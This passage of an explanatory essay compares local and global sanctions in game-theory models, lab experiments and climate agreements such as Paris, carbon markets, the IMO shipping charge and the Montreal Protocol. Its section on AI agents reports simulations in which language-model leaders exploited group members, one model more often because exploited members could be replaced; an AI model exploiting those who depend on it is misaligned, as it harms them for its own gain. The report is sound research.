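| Learning | Spread policies that work | Players copy strategies, but every institution has the same tax and fine |
| Local knowledge | Catch rule-breakers and fit rules to the place | No. Every active institution catches every defector it covers |
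| Communication and trust | Make people willing to contribute if others do | No |
| Overlapping jurisdictions | Provide backup and more chances to cooperate | No. A group has at most one institution |
| Overarching rules | Settle disputes and restrain groups that free-ride | No |

Some of these omissions probably make local institutions look weaker than they are. If a distant global body caught only a third of defectors, its expected fine would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, no more than the cost of contributing. Local monitors who know the people involved might catch nearly all defectors. Players who could communicate might also agree to found an institution together instead of waiting for enough punishers to appear by chance. This would help global institutions too, but probably local ones more, because four players can agree more easily than 100.

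The sanctions also work differently. The model's fine is three times the cost of contributing and doesn't increase with repeat offences. In the arrangements Ostrom studied, a small first penalty could be enough, because it reminded the offender of the rule and showed everyone else that cheating was noticed. The model's players don't remember offences or care whether others comply, so a fine as small as 0.02 would hardly affect them. The 2013 result therefore supports local deterrence but provides little evidence on whether mild, graduated penalties would work.

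Learning is similarly limited, because players can copy a successful punisher but no group can discover a better fine. The voting founders in Garrido and colleagues' model come closer to Ostrom's idea.

### A different route: overlapping coalitions

Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with their 2020 coalition model, which has no sanctions. In that model, the outcome depends on how much players can learn by comparing their earnings with others'.

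If all members belong to one coalition, cooperators and defectors receive the same benefit, and their earnings differ only by the cost of contributing. A player who copies whoever earns more therefore copies defectors, even when each contribution returns far more to the contributor than it costs.

With many overlapping coalitions, there is something to compare. A cooperator's coalitions always include at least one contributor, the cooperator, so on average they produce more than a defector's. Suppose there are m members in coalitions of n, and the benefit rises in proportion to contributions. The equations then imply that comparing average earnings shows players a fraction

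(m − n) ÷ (m − 1)

of what a contribution returns to the person who makes it.

The model has a parameter, α, that holds coalitions to a smaller size when it is larger. The table shows its effect when 60 of 100 players are members and a contribution costs 1 and returns 2 to the contributor:

| α | Players in a coalition | Share of the return that players can see | Apparent gain from contributing |
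|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0% | −1.00 |
| 2 | about 39 | 36% | −0.29 |
| 5 | about 12 | 81% | +0.63 |

A player who understood the game would see a gain of 1 in every row. In small coalitions, players who only copy others come close to seeing the same gain.

This is more than the usual advantage of small groups. If five players form the only coalition, n equals m and the fraction is zero, because they have no other coalition to compare with theirs. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore warn that decentralisation without overlap may not give people enough incentive to cooperate.

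The advantage also fades as coalitions grow. With 90 members and an α of 5, a coalition has about 61 players, who can see only a third of the return, so contributing looks like a loss again. Even with small coalitions, cooperation in the simulations sometimes collapsed suddenly and then recovered.

The comparisons are unusually informative because, in the model, players behave the same way in every coalition they join and all coalitions play the same game. A government that contributes to a forestry agreement but free-rides on a shipping agreement would give others a much less useful example to copy.

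In the 2013 model, local institutions do better than a global one because they need fewer founders, not because they give players better information about what they gain by contributing. Both versions use groups of four drawn from 100 players, and players compare their average payoffs across many such groups. In the earlier example population with 60 contributors, one player's contribution decides whether a group succeeds about 44% of the time. Cooperators' groups succeed 43 percentage points more often than defectors' groups, so under either kind of institution, players who compare payoffs already see nearly all of what they gain by contributing.

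The two models therefore support small bodies for different reasons. Overlapping coalitions help when contributing is already worthwhile but players fail to notice, as with a city that could save money by insulating its buildings. They do nothing when a contribution costs the contributor more than it returns. Fines can make such a contribution worthwhile, provided somebody pays to enforce them. A real agreement may need both coalitions and fines, because some emission cuts pay for themselves but many don't.

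### Power, cost and leakage

Morrison and colleagues argue that research on polycentric governance has paid too little attention to power. Some actors have formal authority to make rules and allocate money. Others influence how officials apply the rules from day to day, or decide which facts and experts count. In Brazil, for example, members of river basin committees could represent a sector for only two years, but well-connected members stayed on by arranging to represent a different one. This kept valuable experience on the committees but crowded out other people.

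The 2013 model can't show whether local institutions are fairer than a global one, or harder to capture, because all its players have equal weight, punishers can't choose whom to fine, and nobody profits from running an institution.

Defenders of polycentric governance can point out that different levels may check each other. Ostrom wrote that larger units can deal with local tyrants and unfair discrimination. But the larger units need real authority to do that, and Morrison and colleagues report that central governments tend to keep ultimate control even when they appear to hand it over, so a system can be called polycentric while its central government keeps final authority.

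Having many governing bodies also creates more work, because they have to consult each other, reach agreements and enforce them. This work increases when the units are very small, and conflicting policies can lead to duplicated effort or gridlock. The 2013 model includes none of these problems. Each punisher pays the same tax whether there is one institution or twenty, and institutions never have to negotiate with each other.

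The 1961 article's partial answer is that a small government can decide what service it wants and buy it from a larger producer. Under the Lakewood Plan, small cities near Los Angeles bought police patrols from the county at a set price per car. Groups in an international agreement could similarly share a monitoring agency while setting their own penalties. This would reduce the cost of running many institutions but not the effort needed to get them to agree.

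Leakage, where a rule in one place pushes the harmful activity elsewhere, is a more serious problem for local sanctions. Ostrom acknowledged it as a weakness of action below the global level and gave the European chemical industry as an example. European producers pay for their emissions and compete with producers elsewhere who don't, so production and its emissions may move abroad.

Groups in the 2013 model form at random, so defectors cannot avoid local fines by moving to another group (leakage). A defector who could choose a group would join one with three cooperators and no punisher, and keep the whole endowment. In the example population, with ten punishers, at least 15 of the 25 groups would have no local institution. The expected local fine of 0.083 could fall to zero for any defector free to move, unless groups could refuse entry, but moving would not let a defector escape an active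 global institution.

### Mixed evidence from climate policy

*Polycentric Climate Governance* (Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema, 2024) reviewed 28 empirical studies of efforts to cut emissions. Local initiatives spread more easily when they shared knowledge and belonged to international networks. National governments also mattered because they set targets, provided money and imposed sanctions for non-compliance. Where governments did too little, private initiatives could turn into greenwashing.

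Involving several levels of government sometimes blocked policy instead of improving it. Cities also faced a conflict between sharing their best ideas and competing for green jobs. Local authorities in the Covenant of Mayors, a European Union programme, generally found it useful, but their performance depended heavily on local circumstances.

These studies provide better evidence of how polycentric governance works than of whether it cuts emissions more than the alternatives do. Most examined one case or compared a few, and none analysed the global scale. Kellner and colleagues found little research on power, and most of the national and local studies took place in Europe. But the evidence does suggest that local action cannot replace the state.

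Ostrom answered criticism of local policies by arguing that large bodies fail too. Canada's fisheries department relied on a flawed model of cod stocks and dismissed warnings from local fishers, and in 1992 the stock collapsed. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an international scheme paid companies to avoid emitting HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas. The payments were so high that manufacturers began making the gas so they could be paid to destroy it. Ostrom cites an estimate that buyers paid more than €4.7 billion for cuts that should have cost about €100 million.

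These cases are a good reason not to rely on a single global policy, but they don't show that local bodies could have done the same job, and Ostrom did not claim that they could. In the 2010 article, Ostrom called global efforts a necessary part of the long-term solution but objected to waiting for a global agreement before doing anything else.

### The polycentric claims that the result supports

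The 2013 result supports the claim that small groups can start enforcing rules when there is too little support for a large institution. Polycentric theorists usually explain local success by trust and communication. The model's players have neither, so the result adds to the theory by showing that local sanctions can sometimes work without them. The result still depends on the model's other assumptions, especially that a small tax can pay for large fines.

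The result provides no evidence that small bodies learn faster, monitor better or treat people more fairly. Those claims rest on field studies, such as those on forests and police, and some of the claims are still weakly tested for climate policy.

The 2013 game also provides little evidence about problems that cross boundaries, because it confines each loss to one group. In the 1961 article's terms, each good fits within the boundaries of the body that provides it, which is the case where the argument for local control was already strongest. Pasadena's smog is more like a game in which the whole population shares one target.

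For problems of that kind, the theory relies on overarching rules, which the model omits. For example, a higher authority could require every group to maintain an institution. The sanctions would still be local but would no longer depend on volunteers. Nearly every group in the 2013 game would then succeed, as with the permanent local institutions considered earlier.

A state government can impose such a requirement on its cities. Sovereign countries would first have to agree on a body with that power and pay for it, which brings back the problem of founding a global institution. This might be easier, since the body would supervise a limited number of local institutions instead of fining every defector itself. Nobody has yet tested this with the 2013 model.

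## Checking the model against experiments with people and AI agents

The 2013 result depends on three claims about behaviour: some players will pay for a sanctioning body, it is easier to find enough founders for a small body than for a large one, and players who don't pay displace those who do. The 2008 collective-risk experiment can't test these claims because its players couldn't fine anyone. Most of the relevant experiments use public goods games, in which every contribution benefits other players and the group has no target to reach.

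### Whether people pay for sanctions

People often come to prefer sanctions after seeing how they work. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, seven groups of 12 people played 30 rounds. In each round, players chose between a game without sanctions and one in which they could reward or punish each other. A punisher gave up one token to reduce another player's tokens by three. In the first round, 37% chose the game with sanctions. By the last round, 93% did, and those players were contributing nearly everything they could.

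In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European labs. The share of players who chose the game with sanctions in the last round ranged from 64% in Oxford to 97% in Zurich. Five labs met all the criteria for a successful replication. In Oxford and Warsaw, players in the game with sanctions contributed far more than those in the game without them, but did not earn significantly more.

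These players acted individually and paid only when they punished someone, whereas punishers in the 2013 model pay a tax every round. *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015) tested a punishment fund closer to the model's. It put 238 students into 18 groups of 12 to 14 for 50 rounds. Each round, students could sit out or join a game with no punishment, individual punishment or a punishment fund.

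In the fund game, contributing to the common good cost 1 unit, and paying into the fund cost another 0.5. Every defector lost 1 unit for each player who paid into the fund. In half of the groups, contributors who had not paid into the fund lost the same amount. This rule made a large difference:

| | Fund fines defectors only | Fund also fines contributors who don't pay into it |
|---|---|---|
| Students choosing the fund game in the first round | 31% | 36% |
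| Students choosing it in the last round | 19% | 63% |
| Groups that settled on it | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Decisions in the fund game to pay into the fund | 54 of 1,149 | 3,155 of 3,174 |
| Decisions in all games to contribute to the common good | 49% | 88% |

The 2013 institutions fine only defectors, and under that rule fewer than 5% of decisions in the fund game supported the fund. This result counts against the model, but the experiment's conditions were also less favorable to the fund. Paying into the fund cost half as much as contributing, compared with 30% in the model. One payer's fine only cancelled what a defector saved, whereas in the model the fine is three times as large. The students also faced no collective loss, which might have given them another reason to contribute.

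Traulsen and colleagues found the same pattern within groups of five. When a fund was the only way to punish, few players paid into it during the first ten rounds. The experimenters then began fining contributors who had not paid into the fund, and in the last ten rounds a majority paid 83% of the time. With only six groups, this was not significantly different from half. In eight other groups, where players could also punish individually, a majority paid 87.5% of the time, which was significantly different from half.

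Stable funding was expensive. If all five players contributed, each would earn €1.05 a round if nobody paid into the fund and €0.55 if everyone did. Actual earnings fell by about a third once the stricter rule began. The tax in the 2013 model is much smaller, so a similar rule there would cost players only about 3% of what they keep when everyone contributes.

Even a cost that everybody shares can discourage people from adopting sanctions. *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) reviews 39 experiments. In one of them, groups of five could change the rules so that nobody would gain by being the only defector. When the change was free, about half the groups chose it at first, and all did from the second vote onwards. When it had a fixed cost, no group chose it at first, and only half ever did.

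### Whether free-riders displace the founders

In the 2013 model, second-order free-riders displace punishers who have already succeeded. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a fund that fined only defectors never attracted enough support to become established. The experiment therefore shows that second-order free-riding can stop an institution from starting, but it provides less evidence about how a successful one would decline.

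A minority of players who punish others can apparently sustain cooperation for dozens of rounds, even when punishing costs them money. In the groups whose fund had the stricter rule, only 9% of decisions in the individual-punishment game were to punish. Players who punished earned 3.78 units on average, compared with 4.77 for those who contributed without punishing. Yet only 16% of decisions in that game were to defect. Lo Iacono and colleagues similarly found that between 16% and 30% of high contributors punished others.

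This minority resembles the small reserve of punishers in the 2013 model. The model's punishers arise from random changes of strategy, but people may punish because free-riding angers them or seems unfair. If so, the supply of punishers could be steadier than the model assumes, at least while people can see others free-riding.

Most of the students followed payoffs, as the model assumes. Zhang and colleagues classed 79% of them as social learners, students who made at least 90% of their decisions by switching to a strategy that was earning more or keeping one that was earning the most. The design encouraged this by showing students what every strategy had earned and giving them only 15 seconds to choose.

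Copying this reliable would be a problem for local institutions. If selection were ten times as strong as in the baseline model, mutation would sustain less than one punisher on average instead of about six. The local advantage at low risk therefore depends partly on players often ignoring small payoff differences.

### Whether small bodies are easier to found

None of these experiments compares many small sanctioning bodies with one large body in a collective-risk game, so none tests the 2013 result directly. Dannenberg and Gallier's survey can't contain such a test either, because it leaves out games with a contribution threshold. It does separate experiments where cooperation benefits only a subgroup from those where it benefits everyone.

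That difference matters when people can decide individually whether to join an institution. When only members benefited, average participation rose from 45% at the first choice to 84% at the last. When outsiders benefited too, it barely changed, from 51% to 49%. These averages come from different games, so comparing them doesn't isolate the cause, but they support the concern that the 2013 model makes local institutions look better by confining each loss to one group.

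An experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues resembles the model's global institution. Groups of six people played in pairs and voted on a penalty that would apply to every pair. When they voted repeatedly, the share of groups adopting the penalty rose from 55% to 90%. People cooperated 98% of the time with the penalty and 17% without it. Groups had little difficulty founding an institution that covered everyone because a majority could bind all members, whereas punishers in the 2013 model have to volunteer one by one. Six people are far fewer than 100, but the result suggests that how an institution is founded may matter as much as its size.

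The number of founders required also had mixed effects. Gerber and colleagues studied groups of four in which members of an institution had to contribute everything and outsiders could free-ride. In the first round, 63% of groups founded an institution when three members were enough, compared with 41% when all four had to join. By the last round, participation was 33% with the lower requirement and 59% with the higher one. The lower requirement made an institution easier to start, as the 2013 model predicts, but let one player stay out and free-ride on the others.

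*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) shows how strongly people object to that. Groups of four played 20 rounds, and each player had 20 points a round. Players first said whether they wanted to join an institution that would make its members contribute all their points. It was set up only if everyone who wanted to join then agreed, and its members shared the cost of 2 points.

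In one version, each point contributed gave every player 0.4 points. If the institution had three members, each member earned about 23 points, more than the 20 they would have if nobody contributed. A non-member who contributed nothing earned 44. When exactly three players were willing to join, they set up the institution only 23% of the time, even though refusing would usually cost them money. When all four were willing, they set it up 69% of the time overall and 94% of the time in the last five rounds.

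This objection could arise if the groups shared one atmosphere, but not in the 2013 model, where they are separate. Prospective members of a regional institution would see outsiders benefiting at their expense. Kosfeld and colleagues' results suggest that they might then refuse to found it, even when it would leave them better off. The model can't capture this because its players care only about their own payoffs.

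People may also join more readily when they know that an institution can't exist without them. In groups of ten studied by McEvoy and colleagues, 73% of players joined in the first round when the institution needed six members, and 98% did when it needed all ten. This effect might help a treaty among a few large countries, but it would help much less with the 2013 global institution, which needs any 25 of 100 players, because each player can hope that others will volunteer.

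Refunds could make an institution easier to found at either level. Andreoni and Gee let groups of four invest in an institution that would punish the lowest contributor, and refunded the money if the group didn't raise enough. About 85% of groups founded one. In the 2013 model, refunding the tax when there are too few punishers would reduce a lone punisher's disadvantage under a global institution from 0.13 to 0.10, which is the cost of contributing.

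Differences between members can help small groups too. *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors* reports an experiment in which one punisher was enough, as in the model's groups of four. When punishing cost some members less than others, groups could leave the task to the member with the lowest cost, without any discussion. All punishers in the 2013 model pay the same tax, so no player is the obvious one to found an institution.

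Monitoring may also affect the size of the groups people choose. *The Delegation Dilemma* describes experiments with members of Chilean fisheries, who often formed a single coalition that included everyone when monitoring was cheap. Without monitoring, they formed many more coalitions, which were significantly smaller. The 2013 model assumes that institutions of any size can identify every defector for free, so it can't be used to predict how this effect would change the comparison between local and global institutions.

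A direct test of the model could use 24 people who play the collective-risk game in groups of four and change groups every round. A local institution would need one founder, and a global institution would need six. Running the game with local institutions, with a global institution, and with none, at low and high perceived risk, would show whether people produce the same pattern as the model.

### Groups formed by AI agents

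*The Delegation Dilemma* studied a related problem in which AI agents could form groups and hand decisions to a leader. The game had no fines or collective-risk threshold. Members could restrain a leader only by leaving, so the experiment is more relevant to group size and stability than to sanctions.

In its simulations, each group shared a fixed cost of 1 per round equally. Members other than the leader also lost 0.6 per round by giving up control. An agent on its own paid the full cost of 1. Joining a group of two would cost 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, but joining a group of three would cost 0.33 + 0.6 = 0.93, so three was the smallest group worth joining.

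There was also a maximum group size at which the threat of exit could restrain a leader. A leader could take 0.4 per round from a member, who could not leave for five rounds. The game continued after each round with probability 0.99, so exploiting one member earned the leader 1.96 on average. Once that member left, the leader had to pay a larger share of the group's cost. If nobody replaced the member, the leader's expected loss was 2.26 in a group of seven and 1.70 in a group of eight. A self-interested leader should therefore treat members fairly in groups of up to seven.

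More generally, this restraint works when

m × (m − 1) ≤ a × k × δ^L ÷ (d × (1 − δ^L)),

where m is the size of the group, k is its shared cost, d is what the leader takes per round, L is the number of rounds before a member can leave, δ is the probability of continuing after each round and a is the probability that an exploited member notices and leaves. In the simulations, a was 1. If only half of exploited members left, the limit would fall from seven to five.

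Dividing all 30 agents into groups of three to seven requires at least five groups. The agents, which ran on the language model GPT-6 Luna, repeatedly formed several groups but spent only about a quarter of their time in groups of the right size. Some groups grew to 14 members.

The threat of exit was weaker than in the theory because leaders could replace the members they lost. Leaders also exploited members more often when one leader began with authority over all 30 agents (53% of the time after the first period) than when the agents began independently (42%). Members who started under a single leader ended up slightly worse off on average than if they had stayed on their own.

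Another test gave the larger model GPT-6 Sol the same decisions that Luna had faced. The two models were almost equally willing to lead, but Sol chose to exploit at least one more member in 42% of 1,988 decisions, compared with 32% for Luna. In the cases where only Sol did so, its explanations mostly mentioned that other members would replace those who left, while Luna's mostly mentioned the higher costs for the leader. Sol never ran a whole population, so its choices did not affect what happened next. A comparison of two models also can't show that larger models exploit others more.

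The agents were eager to lead, but this does not show that they would fund sanctions. A leader avoided the cost of giving up control and could profit from the other members, whereas a punisher in the 2013 model pays for something that benefits everyone. The simulations also suggest that small bodies may have another advantage: each member's departure hurts the leader more, provided that members are hard to replace.

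*The Delegation Dilemma* also cites studies of elected leaders among AI agents, and of reputation, mediation and contracts as ways to sustain cooperation. It mentions no test that compares local and global sanctions funded by AI agents. The 24-player experiment could be such a test if AI agents replaced the people. The agents should run on several language models, because agents on the same model might all pay the tax or all refuse. In that case, a founding threshold of six would be no harder to reach than a threshold of one, and local institutions would lose their main advantage.

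## Choosing the level of sanctions in a climate agreement

Nobody has yet compared local and global sanctions directly in an experiment, so people drafting a climate agreement have to rely on the models and on how earlier agreements have fared. Six questions help in applying both, and it is best to take them in this order:

1. Whom would the agreement fine? A government can collect a fine from a company through its courts, but nobody can easily collect one from a government.
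2. Who would impose the fine? If an authority already has the power to do so, nobody has to found one, and the 2013 model's case for small institutions disappears.
3. How many founders does the agreement need? Only parties that will help to pay for enforcement count, however many others support the goal.
4. Who pays for enforcement? The money must be enough to make each offender lose more than it saves by offending.
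5. Does the harm cross group borders? If it does, a group can suffer however well its members behave, and fines have to provide most of the incentive.
6. Do outsiders gain by staying out? If they do, penalties that apply only to members may just keep the agreement small.

The last question needs the most care, because players in the 2013 model can't stay out.

### Fining members and charging outsiders

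A local institution in the 2013 model fines every defector in its group, including those who never agreed to it. A regional treaty is weaker because it can fine only the countries that ratify it, so a country can avoid the fine by not joining.

Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 1 unit more than it gets back, and the treaty fines members 3 units if they don't cut. A member loses 1 by complying and 3 by cheating, so it complies, but a country that never joins loses nothing. Raising the fine to 10 would increase the loss from cheating without making membership more attractive. It might also deter countries that fear missing their targets by accident.

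In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a climate club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, coalitions without such tariffs reduced emissions very little, whereas small tariffs were enough to sustain a large club when the agreed carbon price was modest. They worked less well at high carbon prices, because joining then cost more.

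A tariff hurts an outsider more if the outsider sells more to members. Suppose a country's exports equal 40% of its national income, the tariff costs it 3% of the value of its exports to members, and joining would cost 0.5% of its income. If members bought all its exports, staying out would cost 1.2% of its income. Joining is therefore cheaper than staying out if members buy more than about 42% of its exports.

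A club also has a tipping point, but it depends on how much the members import rather than how many there are. Two or three large economies might reach it when dozens of small ones could not. A club that is too small may also harm its own members, because other countries can retaliate. Karatayev and colleagues suggest that if Western European countries imposed trade sanctions on a non-mitigating majority, each might lose more than each of the countries they sanctioned.

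A border levy charges imports for the emissions from their production, so a clean factory pays little even if its government has no climate policy. This gives foreign companies a reason to cut emissions. It also gives their governments a reason to introduce a carbon price if the importing region deducts any carbon price companies have already paid at home, as the European Union does, because the money then stays in the exporting country. But a border levy gives countries much less reason to join an agreement than a tariff on all their exports does.

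### Five agreements

The answers to the six questions vary widely among five existing or proposed agreements:

| Agreement | Who faces a penalty | Who imposes it | What it takes to start | Do outsiders gain by staying out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Nobody | Nobody | For fines, close to unanimous consent | Hardly, since members face no fines either |
| California–Québec carbon market | Companies with too few allowances | State and provincial regulators | One government | Yes, their companies avoid the carbon price |
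| EU carbon market and border levy | Companies with too few allowances; importers pay the levy | National authorities under EU law | EU legislation | Yes, but less for goods that the levy covers |
| Shipping charge (proposed) | Ships that miss emission targets | Countries where ships are registered or call | Two-thirds of the parties that vote | Little, if ports enforce the rules |
| Montreal Protocol | Mainly non-members, which lose trade | Member countries | Eleven ratifications covering two-thirds of consumption | No, for most countries |

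Governments bear most of the cost of enforcement in all five, whereas individual players in the 2013 model decide in every round whether to pay.

### The Paris Agreement

Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, countries set their own emission targets and report on their progress. A committee looks into compliance, but the agreement requires it to be non-punitive. Parties can free-ride on each other, as the 2013 model assumes, but the model also assumes that enough supporters will produce fines, and under the agreement no level of support triggers any. Disappointing results under the Paris Agreement are therefore not evidence that global sanctions don't work.

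Members can also leave. The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, and its exit from the wider UN climate convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026) gives the UN's latest estimates of warming by 2100. The world will be 2.6°C warmer than before industrialisation if countries keep all their promises, and 2.8°C warmer if they continue on their current path instead.

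Even if they worked perfectly, fines for broken promises could prevent only about 0.2°C of warming. Temperatures would still rise far above the Paris Agreement's goal of staying well below 2°C. Because countries set their own targets, the threat of a fine would also encourage them to promise less. Sanctions would help much more if countries also committed to larger emissions cuts.

Both would be very hard to add. The annual UN climate conference makes decisions by consensus, so the founding threshold is close to 100%. In November 2026 the conference in Antalya ended without its main pact, after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the text lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. About 80 countries did sign up to a separate target of getting 35% of their final energy from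 electricity by 2035. A smaller group can evidently act without the rest, but a pledge like this doesn't solve the problem of enforcement.

### Carbon markets in North America and Europe

A carbon market caps total emissions and requires each company it covers to hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits. Companies can trade allowances, so those that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell the allowances they no longer need. In the EU, a company that hands in too few pays an inflation-adjusted penalty of €100 for each missing allowance and still owes the allowances. In California, it has to hand in four allowances for each one it missed.

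These markets support one of the 2013 model's claims, that a small group can start fining emitters before the rest of the world is ready. But the groups didn't have to find volunteers to pay for enforcement, because their governments already had courts, regulators and tax revenue. The model's assumption that a successful group escapes the harm also fails, because California can meet its own target and still suffer from emissions in Texas or China.

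Vasconcelos and colleagues cite the Western Climate Initiative, which led to the California–Québec market, as an example of a local initiative that grew, but it also lost members. It began in 2007 and soon included seven US states and four Canadian provinces. Six of the states left in 2011, before trading started. Ontario linked its market with California's and Québec's in 2018 and left the same year after a change of government.

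*Washington Governor Bob Ferguson and California Governor Gavin Newsom take next steps* (Washington Governor's Office, 2026) describes the part that has survived. California launched its market in 2013 and linked it with Québec's in 2014. Washington opened a market in 2023 and expects to link it with the other two in 2027. Washington has finished its preparations, but California's regulator still has to complete a public process, and Québec is updating its rules.

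Eleven governments had joined the initiative, but at first only two ran a linked market with binding rules, so the number of members greatly overstated its strength. Even that successful pair has taken 13 years to come close to adding a lasting third member, and von Kaenel (2026), in *Washington, California and Québec move to link carbon markets*, reports that carbon pricing is under new political pressure.

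Incentives partly explain the slow growth. A larger market offers members steadier prices and a wider choice of cheap emission cuts, but a neighbouring state that stays out faces no penalty. Local institutions in the 2013 model also cannot pressure other groups.

The EU's market started in 2005 on a much larger scale. EU law can bind a member country that voted against it, which makes the EU closer to the model's local institution than an ordinary treaty is. The EU also shows that a real authority can weaken its own rules, whereas the model's fine stays the same as long as there are enough punishers.

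In July 2026 the European Commission proposed letting companies keep free allowances for longer and use international carbon credits from 2036, as CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) reports. In *EU ETS amendments* (2026), written for the campaign group Sandbag, Neder argues that these proposals and those of the European Parliament's lead negotiator would make the EU's emissions trading system less ambitious.

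Free allowances don't remove the incentive to cut emissions, because a company can still sell the ones it doesn't use. International credits could weaken the incentive more if they let companies emit more at home in return for doubtful cuts abroad. The pressure for either comes from the companies that pay, and it can continue for years after the institution is secure.

### The proposed charge on shipping

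Shipping causes about 3% of greenhouse gas emissions. A single worldwide rule makes particular sense for it because a ship can change its route or country of registration far more easily than a factory can move. In April 2025 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN body that regulates shipping, approved the draft Net-Zero Framework, which would set two tiers of limits on emissions from ships' fuel. Ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would help developing countries clean up their shipping.

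Like the model's global institution, the proposal has no effect until enough countries adopt it. It also deals with outsiders, because members of the treaty that the framework would amend must not treat ships from non-member countries more favourably than others. Registering a ship in a non-member country would therefore bring little advantage if it still had to call at members' ports. One difference from the model is that governments vote on the charge but shipping companies pay it.

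Adopting the Net Zero Framework requires the support of two-thirds of the treaty's parties that vote. At a meeting in spring 2026, 55 countries supported the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to *Progress with Net Zero Framework*, published by the shipmasters' federation IFSMA. If only those 106 countries voted, adoption would need 71 votes, so the framework's majority was 16 votes short. No ship pays anything under the framework until it is adopted.

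The United States and Saudi Arabia led the group that blocked adoption in October 2025, while the EU, China, Brazil and small island states supported the framework. The latest talks ended on 4 December 2026 without a vote. Countries instead agreed on the outline of a new text, which Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes as weaker. Negotiations will continue in April 2027. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that, under the current outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin in 2030.

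The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said that forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines, implementation and verification. This worry is reasonable because governments that lost the vote would still have to inspect ships and check their fuel, so winning a vote doesn't guarantee that enough governments will enforce the rules. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations also dispute the IMO's authority to impose the charge, because they consider any mandatory contribution to be outside the scope of the treaty.

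The compromise could also remove most of the penalty. One option in the new outline would let companies that miss their targets invest in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund. A company loses the full $100 it pays into a fund, but loses nothing by putting $100 into a project that earns as much as its other investments. If companies could freely choose to invest instead, the fine would be close to zero and would not deter them, however many founders there were.

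The United States has proposed a voluntary reward mechanism. Rewards do better than fines in several of the models, but those models specify where the money comes from. A voluntary scheme would have to find contributors to fund the rewards, which is the problem the sanctions were supposed to solve.

The EU's carbon market already covers voyages to and from European ports. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, wants a global measure to replace regional charges once it is in force, so that ships don't pay twice for the same emissions. If countries adopted the global measure in 2027 and dropped regional charges immediately, ships could go without either charge until 2030. Keeping regional charges until then would avoid the gap in enforcement that a badly timed switch produces in Karatayev and colleagues' model.

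### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol shows that international sanctions don't have to start small. In 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer without first making regional agreements. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty.

The 2013 model treats all players as equal, so every punisher counts the same and a global institution needs 25 of them. This assumption doesn't hold for the Montreal Protocol, which needed only 11 ratifications to take effect, provided that those countries accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled. A few rich economies consumed most of these chemicals, so a small number of countries could start a global agreement.

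Members also restricted trade in the chemicals, and in some products containing them, with countries that had not joined. As membership grew, outsiders lost suppliers and customers, as they would with a climate club. From 1990 a fund helped developing countries pay for the change, which gave them a reason to join beyond avoiding the trade restrictions.

The trade restrictions became cheaper to enforce as they succeeded, because fewer countries remained outside. The tax in the 2013 model doesn't fall as compliance rises. A penalty should last much longer if it costs those who set it up little once everyone complies.

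The case doesn't prove that a similar climate treaty would work. Only a few industries made the chemicals, and they could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, whereas almost every part of the economy uses fossil fuels. Rich countries also had a strong interest in protecting their own citizens from ultraviolet radiation. Trade measures helped to achieve full participation under these favorable conditions, but they might not have done so if joining had been as expensive as deep emission cuts are for many countries.

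### When emissions move elsewhere

The strongest objection to local climate sanctions is leakage, which means that cutting emissions in one place can raise them in another. If a region cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes and emissions elsewhere rise by 20 tonnes as a result, the leakage rate is 20% and global emissions fall by 80 tonnes.

When one region cuts its emissions, production can move abroad and raise emissions there. Lower demand for coal and oil in the first region can also reduce their world price, so people elsewhere burn more. And governments may do less if they see others doing more.

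One reply is that a local agreement still helps unless leakage reaches 100%, meaning that each tonne cut at home adds at least a tonne elsewhere. This could happen in one industry if production moved to much dirtier factories, but it is unlikely across a whole economy because many emissions come from buildings, local transport and power stations that can't easily move. Leakage is a much better argument for protecting a few exposed industries than for doing nothing until the whole world agrees.

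A border levy can provide some of that protection. Suppose making a tonne of steel causes two tonnes of emissions and the carbon price is €80 a tonne. A European producer without free allowances pays €160 per tonne of steel. A levy of the same amount on imported steel removes the foreign producer's cost advantage in Europe.

The EU applies such a levy to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. But importers could avoid the steel charge by buying finished products made of foreign steel. On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to extend the levy to 417 finished products made largely of steel or aluminium, starting in 2028. The agreement still needs formal adoption, and Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that it allows temporary exemptions in serious and unforeseen circumstances.

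Closing such gaps takes a lot of work. To qualify for the extension, a product's carbon cost must be at least 5% of its total cost, imports must supply at least 10% of the EU market, and its production must cause at least 150,000 tonnes of emissions. The extension should raise annual imports under the levy from €111 billion to €265 billion, according to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026). That is still only about a tenth of the EU's goods imports.

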